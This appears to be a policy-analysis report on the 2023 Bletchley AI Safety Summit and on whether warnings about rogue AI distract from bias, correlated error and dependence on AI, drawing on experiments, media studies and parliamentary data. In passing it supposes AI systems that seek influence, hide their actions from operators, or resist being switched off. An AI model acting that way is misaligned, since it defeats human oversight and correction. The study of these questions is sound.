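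Participants left eight more ambitious ideas for later summits. These included giving voluntary commitments legal force, presuming that some models are dangerous until their developers prove otherwise, addressing election interference, and distributing AI's benefits fairly.

Disinformation also partly returned to the agenda. In its summaries of the second day, also titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government recorded ministers' concern about deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people) in the following year's elections. The summary for that session called for rapid collaboration between governments and industry. Disinformation may have returned because it resembles misuse in having a culprit and a date by which the damage will happen, unlike accumulated delegation.

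### How accumulated delegation dropped out

Accumulated delegation was prominent in the discussion paper that the UK government published a week before the summit. The paper listed two factors that could contribute to loss of control. The first was that people increasingly hand important decisions to AI and find it difficult to take them back, a process the paper compared to climate change. The second was AI systems that actively seek influence, though the paper warned that experts disagreed about how likely this was.

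The paper's evidence for the first factor included systems already in use, such as recommendation algorithms that lead people to consume more extremist content and medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients. The paper also cited a Deloitte survey in which 43% of users of generative AI wrongly believed that it always produces factually correct answers.

Both sides of the later dispute tend to overlook this part of the government's paper. Critics accuse the government of seeing only rogue machines, although the paper put ordinary dependence on AI first. Defenders credit Bletchley with putting loss of control on the international agenda, but they rarely mention that dependence, which is half of that problem, was mostly left out.

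The Declaration described loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That wording fits a model that acts against instructions much better than a council that has lost its expert staff. The agreed testing has the same limit, because a test before release examines the model before any organisation depends on it. Among the eight ideas for later, the closest to addressing this dependence were testing AI in the settings where people use it and requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. An off-switch would not have helped the housing office, which could already turn its software off but had nobody left to do the work.

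CSIS credits the summit with more, writing that delegates "resolved to define" a set of decisions that AI should not make. The chair's summary does not go that far, and it neither lists such decisions nor specifies who would list them or by when. Delegates therefore discussed the accumulated delegation of decisions to AI but agreed no specific action on it. Of the summit's results, the scientific review had the most scope to address it.

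Clifford's evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee suggests how the subject of dependence on AI got lost. He mentioned the catastrophic risk of putting more and more social and economic processes under AI control, then defined safety through two questions: what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, and whether their actions match the user's intentions. He presented the second question as the answer to that risk, but users can become dependent on a system that does exactly what they intend. The discussion paper has a similar weakness. Its section on delegation is about handing control to "misaligned" systems, although the word is used loosely enough to include a faulty medical algorithm.

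### The complaint about topics

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), sent Sunak an open letter. Cantwell-Corn quotes it at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories objected to the focus on "remote 'existential risks'" while algorithms were already getting people fired or unfairly profiling them for loans because of their postcode. They also warned that a handful of companies were gaining more power. PoliticsHome reported that the advisory firm Global Counsel had found that political, business and academic figures were also highly critical of the narrow focus.

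The most prominent objection came from the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, who spoke at the American embassy in London on the first day of the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could threaten humanity, but asked for a definition of AI safety that covered "the full spectrum of AI risk". She described an older patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and asked whether this was not existential for them. She had planned this challenge, since defining AI safety was the first of three goals in a White House briefing note reproduced by The American Presidency Project (2023).

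Her rhetorical question makes the victims hard to ignore, but it applies "existential" to any disaster in one person's life, so it cannot help a government set priorities. Her examples also left out accumulated delegation and correlated error. The open letter came closer to covering these risks because it raised concerns about corporate power. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped to organise the letter, complained that public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". A summit designed by its critics would have covered many more harms, but might still have missed some of those that develop most slowly.

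Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, raised a structural harm inside the summit. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told government leaders and company executives that the push for ever-larger models increased demand for chips, on which Nvidia had a near monopoly, and for cloud computing, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated. She added that the heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Bank of England had both raised concerns about "single points of failure" in finance. The summit's final summary records that participants discussed market concentration, but the agreed measures did not address it.

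A group of civil society participants also issued a joint statement, which the AI Now Institute published as *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation*. They argued that a decade of evidence already justified mandatory testing and transparency, and that the institutions needed for today's harms would also prepare society for later ones. They wanted researchers to examine AI where people use it and to ask whether it was the right tool for the job. That last question is one of the few raised in any of the objections that could prevent accumulated delegation.

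Clifford rejected the idea that the organisers had ignored such harms. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that bias was a safety risk, and that one session had opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's message contained hints that they were working class. He also acknowledged that governments still disagreed about how far bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues.

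The main defence was still the division of labour. Emran Mian, a senior official who appeared with Clifford, said that existing British regulators could deal with harms in their own sectors. He saw the gap in frontier safety, where companies did much of the testing and the government did not want to rely on them alone. Clifford added that, outside frontier systems, AI mostly changes the scale of a problem rather than its nature. People could already fake a photograph of a politician, and a medicine has to be safe whether a person or a machine designed it. His argument works well for the photograph but less well for correlated error, because a regulator who inspects ten lenders one at a time can miss that they are all rejecting the same people.

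Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers it needed against deepfakes. Mian didn't know, because the government was still considering the question. Yet ministers had already decided that they did not need a new AI law, on the grounds that they had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. Mian could fairly point to recent and pending laws on online safety, digital markets and data protection. But the organisers left these harms to other bodies before they had finished checking whether those bodies could deal with them.

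Some critics went further and claimed that the summit did damage. Lulu Shi, an academic at Oxford quoted in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), called the concentration on extinction dangerous because it "leads the debate away" from harms such as surveillance. The summit's papers can't confirm this crowding-out claim, because they show what the organisers left out but not whether those harms received less attention elsewhere as a result.

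### The complaint about invitations

Many of the same people also objected to the guest list. This is a separate complaint from the one about the agenda, since the organisers could have filled a session on bioweapons with trade unionists, or invited only company executives to a summit on workplace algorithms.

The open letter called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions had not been properly represented. Kak called herself one of "woefully few civil society voices" in the room on the second day. Most of the civil society groups that had come to London for the summit met separately at the British Library, according to CSIS.

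The organisers planned for about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, but about 150 attended. They also pointed to 24 events held beforehand at universities, businesses and charities around the country. In its summary of those events, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government recorded that participants broadly agreed with the chosen risks but also raised bias, jobs and disinformation. The government had published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, more than a month before the first of its four official workshops, so people at the workshops could influence the details much more easily than the aims.

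Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that reporters had "massively oversold" the split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about existential risk. The attendees' statement partly supports him, because its signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. But that also weakens the case for the narrow agenda, since even such a group wanted action on existing harms.

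The summit's focus on frontier models made it difficult to leave the companies that built them off the guest list. Attendees warned in the AI Now Institute statement that treating a small part of the industry as the main experts could concentrate power further. Clifford denied that this was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators, arguing that the testing plan put the burden on large companies and spared small ones. He answered the suspicion that large firms wanted rules to keep out competitors, but not the complaint that they had too much say in what the summit discussed.

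Schaake's part in the summit suggests that inviting more people would not, on its own, have broadened the agenda. She chaired the table on society and signed the attendees' statement. Her table produced the starkest warning of the first day, but the testing plan agreed on the second day still focused on the most extreme risks.

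## How could a focus on rogue models narrow a policy agenda, or widen it?

A focus on rogue models could narrow an AI policy agenda by taking up officials' time, by producing laws and tests designed for one model at a time, or by giving influence to people who specialise in one problem. It could also widen the agenda if alarm about a dramatic threat leads governments to hire staff and create legal powers that they later use against other harms. Each of these effects would show up differently in budgets, laws and institutions, so researchers can check which ones occurred.

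### From slogan to causal claim

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted by the philosopher Huw Price in *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology firms investment and weakens calls to regulate them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

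The complaint is older than ChatGPT. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The scholars said that the dominant stories about AI, including those of a cure-all and of superintelligence, distracted the public from what AI could actually do. The interviews show what the scholars believed about the public, but can't establish what the public would have thought about without those stories.

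"Distracts" is a vague verb. Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that talking about existential risk is a distraction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema* magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object to a stronger step. They were answering a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". They argue that making something a priority necessarily diverts attention and resources from other things. That is nearly true by definition, but talking about a risk may not divert anything.

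Testing the claim also requires an estimate of what governments would have spent without the warnings about rogue models. Suppose a ministry's budget for studying AI at work rises from £10 million to £12 million over two years, while its budget for testing frontier models goes from nothing to £100 million. If the ministry would otherwise have spent £30 million on studying AI at work, the warnings cost that research £18 million. If it would have stayed at £10 million, the warnings may have brought in an extra £2 million. Spending trends alone can't settle the dispute because they would be the same in both cases.

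### Attention may be scarcer than worry

Political scientists have long treated attention as a scarce resource. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe a government in which specialists run many policies in parallel, while top politicians can seriously consider only a few at a time. Richards and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They write that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics "have limited bandwidth".

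We can't infer from this limit which issue will lose attention. A debate about runaway AI might displace a fisheries bill without reducing the attention paid to biased hiring software. The critics' case is strongest where a government has a fixed capacity for AI policy, such as one AI bill per parliament or one minister with a small team.

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed a related hypothesis, called the finite pool of worry, that people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Several teams used the Covid-19 pandemic to test it on concern about climate change.

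Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown, for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% of respondents chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19. Yet the share of location-tagged UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

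*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China paid more attention to Covid-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. This weakened support for the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which Weber, a co-author of the paper, had originated.

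Other results are more mixed. Smirnov and Hsieh found that climate tweets became less fearful and angry as Covid-19 cases and deaths rose, according to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022). *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry' for climate change?* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) used a Norwegian panel of 7,998 people. It found a small fall in concern about climate change, according to *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025). The same review cites a survey experiment by Genschel and others in which merely mentioning Covid-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. That is the most useful result for the critics, because support for a policy is closer than worry to what governments respond to.

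On balance, these studies suggest that attention is more limited than worry. A woman may keep fearing that software will reject her job application while her newspaper and her member of parliament spend the month on runaway AI, and a survey of her worries would miss that shift in attention. But a pandemic is a far bigger shock than a set of warnings, and rogue AI and biased AI belong to the same subject, so news about one may also draw attention to the other.

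### Why a culprit makes harm look bigger

To decide which harms deserve their limited time, officials have to judge how bad each one is. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske reported that people judged intended harms to be worse than identical unintended ones.

Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes two of the experiments. In the first, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment reduced his employees' pay. Some were told that he had done it on purpose and others that it was a mistake. The employees lost the same amount either way, but the people who were told it was on purpose rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

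In the second experiment, 55 people read about a town with a water shortage, then watched an itemised list of the damage flash past and estimated the total. The true total was $2,862. People who thought the shortage was unintended guessed $2,753 on average, while those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the river guessed $5,120, or 79% too much. The magazine says the unintended shortage came from an accidental diversion, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* says it came from a drought. The Association reports that the error persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate, and when they let people say separately how much the man should pay as punishment. So participants weren't just using the damage estimate to express anger.

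Professional training may not reduce the tendency to rate intentional harm as more severe than equivalent accidental harm. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* found this tendency in judges, attorneys and people outside the law. The gap was wider among the judges and attorneys, who rated accidental harm as less severe than the other participants did and intentional harm about the same. People also prefer indirect harm to direct harm. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated an older experiment in which people judged an action less wrong when the harm was a by-product.

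In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske argued that if intended harms seem worse, society may spend more public money on them than on unintended harms that do more damage.

Applying these findings to AI is an inference, because the culprits in the experiments were human. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack fits the findings closely. A model that hides what it is doing from its operators probably does too, if people see a purpose in its behaviour. Forty lenders that happen to reject the same borrowers fit badly, because nobody intended the overlap and each refusal is a by-product of ordinary business. The bias would therefore favour misuse most, rogue models next and diffuse harm least. It might also explain why campaigners against algorithmic harm so often look for a company to accuse.

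### Laws and tests built for one model

A law can narrow an agenda even when officials have plenty of time and money. Suppose a parliament that fears rogue models creates a regulator with authority over developers whose models exceed a computing threshold. These developers must report any serious incident their models cause. The forty lenders use small models, so none of them has to report anything, and no single refused loan would count as a serious incident anyway. The regulator's staff may know about correlated lending errors and want to investigate, but they can't demand any lender's records.

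Richards and colleagues warn that rules designed with superintelligence in mind may suit other problems poorly, and that some could do harm. For example, restricting the open release of models might help to contain a rogue system, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

But a gap in one law is weak evidence of crowding out on its own. Banking law may already cover the lenders. Even if it doesn't, the critics still have to show that legislators would have written a broader law if they had been less frightened of rogue models.

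Testing also narrows the agenda. Active loss of control is easier to test than the passive kind, so an institute that starts there will soon have results to show its minister, who will probably fund more of the same. Over a few years the institute hires more people who can build model tests, and they propose more model tests. This could happen even if the institute's founding mandate was to study society as a whole. But the narrowing is partly a matter of habit, since comparing the errors of many models is no harder than testing one for deception.

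### Who gets hired, funded and heard

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp emphasise people and money most. They criticise effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation's fellowship programme also placed a staff member with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

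The staff member's placement is good evidence of access but much weaker evidence that the agenda narrowed, because we don't know what the staff member advised or what Heinrich would have done otherwise. The funding is also weak evidence of narrowing, since a donor who cares about extinction might otherwise have spent the money on pandemics rather than on biased software.

The last way a focus on rogue models could narrow the agenda is through the companies. Müller and Spielkamp argue that distant risks suit them commercially, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and nobody will care about profits if it doesn't. Either way, a company can fund safety research without changing what it sells this year. Schneier on Security (2023) likewise attributes the doomsaying to a technology elite with "enormous power to shape the conversation". The behaviour of executives who signed the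 extinction statement fed this suspicion. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why they didn't shut down their data centres if they thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

But people in the industry have disagreed about which risks to emphasize. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay against making extinction a priority, is a vice-president at Google. Nick Clegg, when he was president of global affairs at Meta, also said that AI's current problems deserved full attention. A company that wants to avoid a law on catastrophic risk has reason to call such risks speculative, just as one with a biased product has reason to talk about the distant future. Firms probably prefer to emphasize whichever risk is less likely to produce a rule that binds them, which depends on the bill before the legislature.

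### How alarm could widen the agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how a scare turns into policy. He described three streams that mostly flow separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and the political mood. Occasionally the three come together and a policy window opens. Advocates with a proposal ready can then attach it to the current problem, even if they designed it for something else.

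Fear of rogue models can help with diffuse harms only if three things happen in order. First, the fear must move politicians who would otherwise have done nothing about AI. Second, they must create something that lasts, such as a staff, a budget or a legal power. Third, someone must use it to address other harms. Richards and colleagues accept the first step. They agree that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers to AI safety, but worry that it may backfire.

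Kingdon also thought that success on one subject makes success on a related one more likely, which he called spillover. The United States regulated car safety in 1966, coal mines in 1969 and workplaces generally in 1970. This sequence fits his idea, but Congress might have acted on mines anyway after an explosion killed 78 people at a West Virginia mine in 1968.

Baumgartner and Jones support the second step. They found that a burst of public attention can leave behind institutions that last for decades after it fades. But a badly designed institution lasts just as long as a good one, so the finding helps the defenders less than it seems to. If ministers write a narrow mandate during the burst, they may be stuck with it.

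Whether the third step works probably depends on what the government built. A power to demand documents from AI companies helps with almost any harm, but a laboratory that measures whether models can help to make a virus helps only with that risk, and its biologists can't easily retrain to audit mortgage lending.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that discourse about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if the discourse has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises.

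They reply, convincingly, that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and ChatGPT both excited investors and alarmed researchers. They also doubt that the discourse gave executives their influence, because tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries while playing down the risks. That is evidence against the discourse being the cause of executives' influence, but an executive who was already powerful could still use it to change the subject.

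They find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. But one product failure is weak evidence about lobbying, and a company in the middle of a public scandal could hardly have changed the subject.

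Their evidence on legislation comes mainly from California and the White House. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. So politicians did not forget present harms. But the vetoed bill supports the critics a little, because the legislature had passed it and one of Newsom's objections was that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive.

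Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, and existential risk is such a broad topic that discussing it may lead people to other risks. They accept that some distraction is possible, but conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported". Their conclusion is fair to the argument as they wrote it, but they took that argument from newspapers and blogs, and it omits legal definitions and testing methods. These could narrow an agenda even while newspapers were writing about bias.

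The *Noema* essay also claims that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Finite attention can't explain this asymmetry by itself, because time policymakers spend on either subject is unavailable for the other. The argument also depends on work on present harms reducing the risk of extinction. Some of this work may do so, such as work on detecting manipulation, but an audit of a hiring system won't show whether an AI agent would resist being switched off.

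### Some distraction could be worth the cost

Even if the focus on rogue models did distract from other risks, that would not settle whether the attention would have been better spent on them. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) argued for taking both kinds of risk seriously, as did Price's later article. His principle is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he takes that as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the human species. By that standard, the journal *Nature* would have needed to be extraordinarily confident that the risk was low before dismissing it.

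In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) also wanted governments to discuss both. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommended that policymakers spend most of their time on urgent risks while still paying attention to the existential one.

Müller and Spielkamp think that such compromises fail once people multiply probabilities by the number of lives at stake. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, it saves 8,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Including 100 trillion future people raises the figure to about 100 million, which outweighs nearly any present harm, even if the one-in-a-million estimate was made up. Price's reply to this kind of worry is that experts' probability estimates for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

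Price is right that a low bar is appropriate for taking a risk seriously. But how much a government should spend on that risk depends on what the next pound would achieve. The low bar also applies to accumulated delegation, which might end in a catastrophe as large as one caused by rogue models.

### What each route predicts

If rogue models draw attention away from other risks, the effect should show up within weeks or months, whereas an institution may take years to turn to a new subject. A count of newspaper articles from 2023 and a review of institutions in 2026 could therefore both be accurate, even if the first supports the critics and the second supports the defenders.

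| Route | What should happen if it operates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Coverage, hearings or bills on other AI harms fall, or grow less than in comparable places, when warnings about rogue models surge | Attention to both rises together, by as much as it would have risen anyway |
| Blame for intended harm | Officials act first on misuse and deception, and last on harms without a culprit, even when the damage is equal | Priorities follow the size of the damage |
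| Legal definitions | Laws passed after the warnings omit harms from many ordinary models, and no other law fills the gap | The same laws, or others, give regulators power over those harms |
| Testing methods | Institutes with broad mandates still publish mostly tests of single models | Institutes study workplaces, markets and groups of models |
| Experts and funders | Priorities change when staff or donors change, with the evidence unchanged | Bodies with different funders choose similar priorities |
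| Industry preference | Companies support rules on distant risks and oppose rules on present harms | Companies oppose binding rules of both kinds |
| Policy window | Governments that had ignored AI create staff, budgets or powers soon after the warnings | They already had such plans, or the warnings produce only speeches |
| Reuse of institutions | Bodies founded out of fear of rogue models later spend money or use powers on other harms | Their work stays narrow, or they close when the fear fades |

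## Do warnings about rogue AI draw attention and money away from other harms?

There is little sign that warnings about rogue AI have made the public care less about AI's other harms. In the best experiments, people who had just read about threats to human existence did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. Figures on news coverage, parliaments, research and grants don't show a clear loss of attention or money for other harms either, though hardly any of them can separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT and everything that followed it. The figures do suggest that accumulated delegation gets little attention, even from people who never mention rogue AI.

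### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in May (half of them British) and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data.

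In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated the existential risks, immediate risks and benefits of AI. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and significance, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

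The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
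| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so the adjusted values set a stricter standard.

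Ratings of six of the seven immediate risks rose among participants who read the existential headlines, although only one of the increases was significant after adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and that the immediate risks were more likely.

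The exception, in the second experiment, deserves some weight. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted P-value of 0.051 was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A contrast effect would explain this, since losing a job may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction.

The third experiment did not repeat the second's fall of 0.42. It found a rise of 0.11, and the published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That range is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42, but it includes smaller falls. The two experiments also differed in ways that could have affected the results. The third had no British participants, and its participants rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas those in the second rated only one, chosen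 at random.

Participants also read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments don't show what a year of such headlines would do. The experiments measured worry, which studies of Covid-19 and climate change suggest is less limited than attention. And because the control group read nothing, the warnings did not replace any other news. In a real newspaper, an editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about hiring software. The experiments could detect whether warnings changed readers' minds, but not whether they reduced coverage of other harms.

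The participants also were not ministers, officials or donors. A minister might remain just as worried about biased software but still use the only free slot in the legislative timetable for a bill on frontier models.

Finally, the immediate risks were ones most people have heard of, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Far fewer people have an opinion about correlated error, such as forty lenders rejecting the same borrowers, or accumulated delegation, such as housing office staff forgetting how to rank applicants. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether warnings distract people from these less familiar risks.

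### Searches and followers in 2023

An informal analysis from late 2023 was the first serious attempt to check against data whether warnings about rogue AI draw attention and money away from other harms. Open letters and resignations had put the risk of human extinction from AI in the news that spring. The author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, complained that both sides were making confident claims without looking at any evidence.

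The main part was a statistical model of Google searches since January 2022. It assumed that interest in a topic such as copyright depends on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other factors left out of the model. On that assumption, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in searches about existential risk lowered interest in copyright by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by about 0.1. It raised interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, by about 0.3. Most of the other estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

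The model is weak because it treats the omitted factors as unrelated to one another. Suppose a Senate committee questions an AI executive about both extinction and biased software at the same hearing. Searches for both will rise, and the model will wrongly show that warnings about extinction increased interest in bias. If a copyright lawsuit happened to begin in a month with little news about extinction, the warnings would instead appear to reduce interest in copyright. The author acknowledged that the causal model was inaccurate and called the result weak evidence.

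The analysis also found that prominent critics of present-day AI harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before it. This counts against the idea that the warnings drew attention away from them. But some of these critics were in the news because they were arguing about extinction, and people who followed them for that reason may never read about present-day harms such as those from tenant screening.

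Search data of this kind could reveal a sudden loss of public curiosity. They could not reveal a minister dropping a bill.

### What would make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found little sign that the public was demanding action on rogue AI. Such a demand might lead politicians to neglect other harms to satisfy voters. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, with three on each topic.

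Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method prevents people from rating everything as important. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

The researchers work for advocacy and policy organisations and want governments to guard against human extinction. They had no obvious reason to hope for this result, which makes it somewhat more credible. But a forced choice always ranks something last, and three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about a subject. The survey also can't detect crowding out, because it didn't measure whether reading about extinction made people less willing to act on jobs.

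This evidence bears only indirectly on the dispute. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely decide policy. Their search data are consistent with low public attention to AI policy. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023 from a very low base, and the Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. So if warnings about rogue models narrowed the agenda, they probably did so through officials, experts and donors, whom none of these surveys covered.

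Trippenbach and colleagues also propose a strategy that reverses the defenders' account of Bletchley. They want campaigners to use concern about jobs and children to win general rules, such as independent audits and testing before release, which could later help prevent catastrophes. They admit that such a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots.

### How much of the news was about existential risk?

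Existential risk took up a fairly small part of the news about AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles that reported negative effects of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks, including loss of control, appeared in 7.24% of the articles. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6%, and legal risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy in 32.9%.

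These figures limit how much crowding out there can have been. If editors had replaced every article that mentioned existential risk with one about another harm, the number of articles on other harms would have grown by about 8% at most. But that is an average over almost three years. It could hide a few weeks in 2023 when stories about extinction filled the front pages, and those may have been the weeks when ministers were deciding what their summit should cover.

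The study is also weakest on stories about structure and power, where the critics' case is strongest. The language model was so bad at recognising these stories that the researchers left the category out of their results. They could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, partly because of paywalls.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a companion paper by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), covers six of these countries over the same period but sorts the harms differently. The least covered category, which appeared in 9.3% of articles, includes over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, and is the closest match to accumulated delegation. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 25% to 45% of articles, depending on the country.

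Warnings about rogue AI are unlikely to have crowded out coverage of gradual harms, because stories about jobs and deepfakes took up far more space. A simpler explanation for the lack of coverage is that journalists report events. A chatbot giving a dangerous answer is an event, but a council's staff lose their skills too gradually for any one day to be news.

### Legislators talk mostly about the benefits

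Parliaments have paid more attention to AI's effect on work, one of the harms that critics feared would be neglected. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those that linked AI to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches linking AI to work therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to nearly 0.6%.

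This is good evidence that attention to work did not decline outright, but it doesn't show that the warnings did no harm, since that attention might have grown faster without them. The researchers did not count speeches about loss of control, so their data can't show whether legislators who talked more about it talked less about work.

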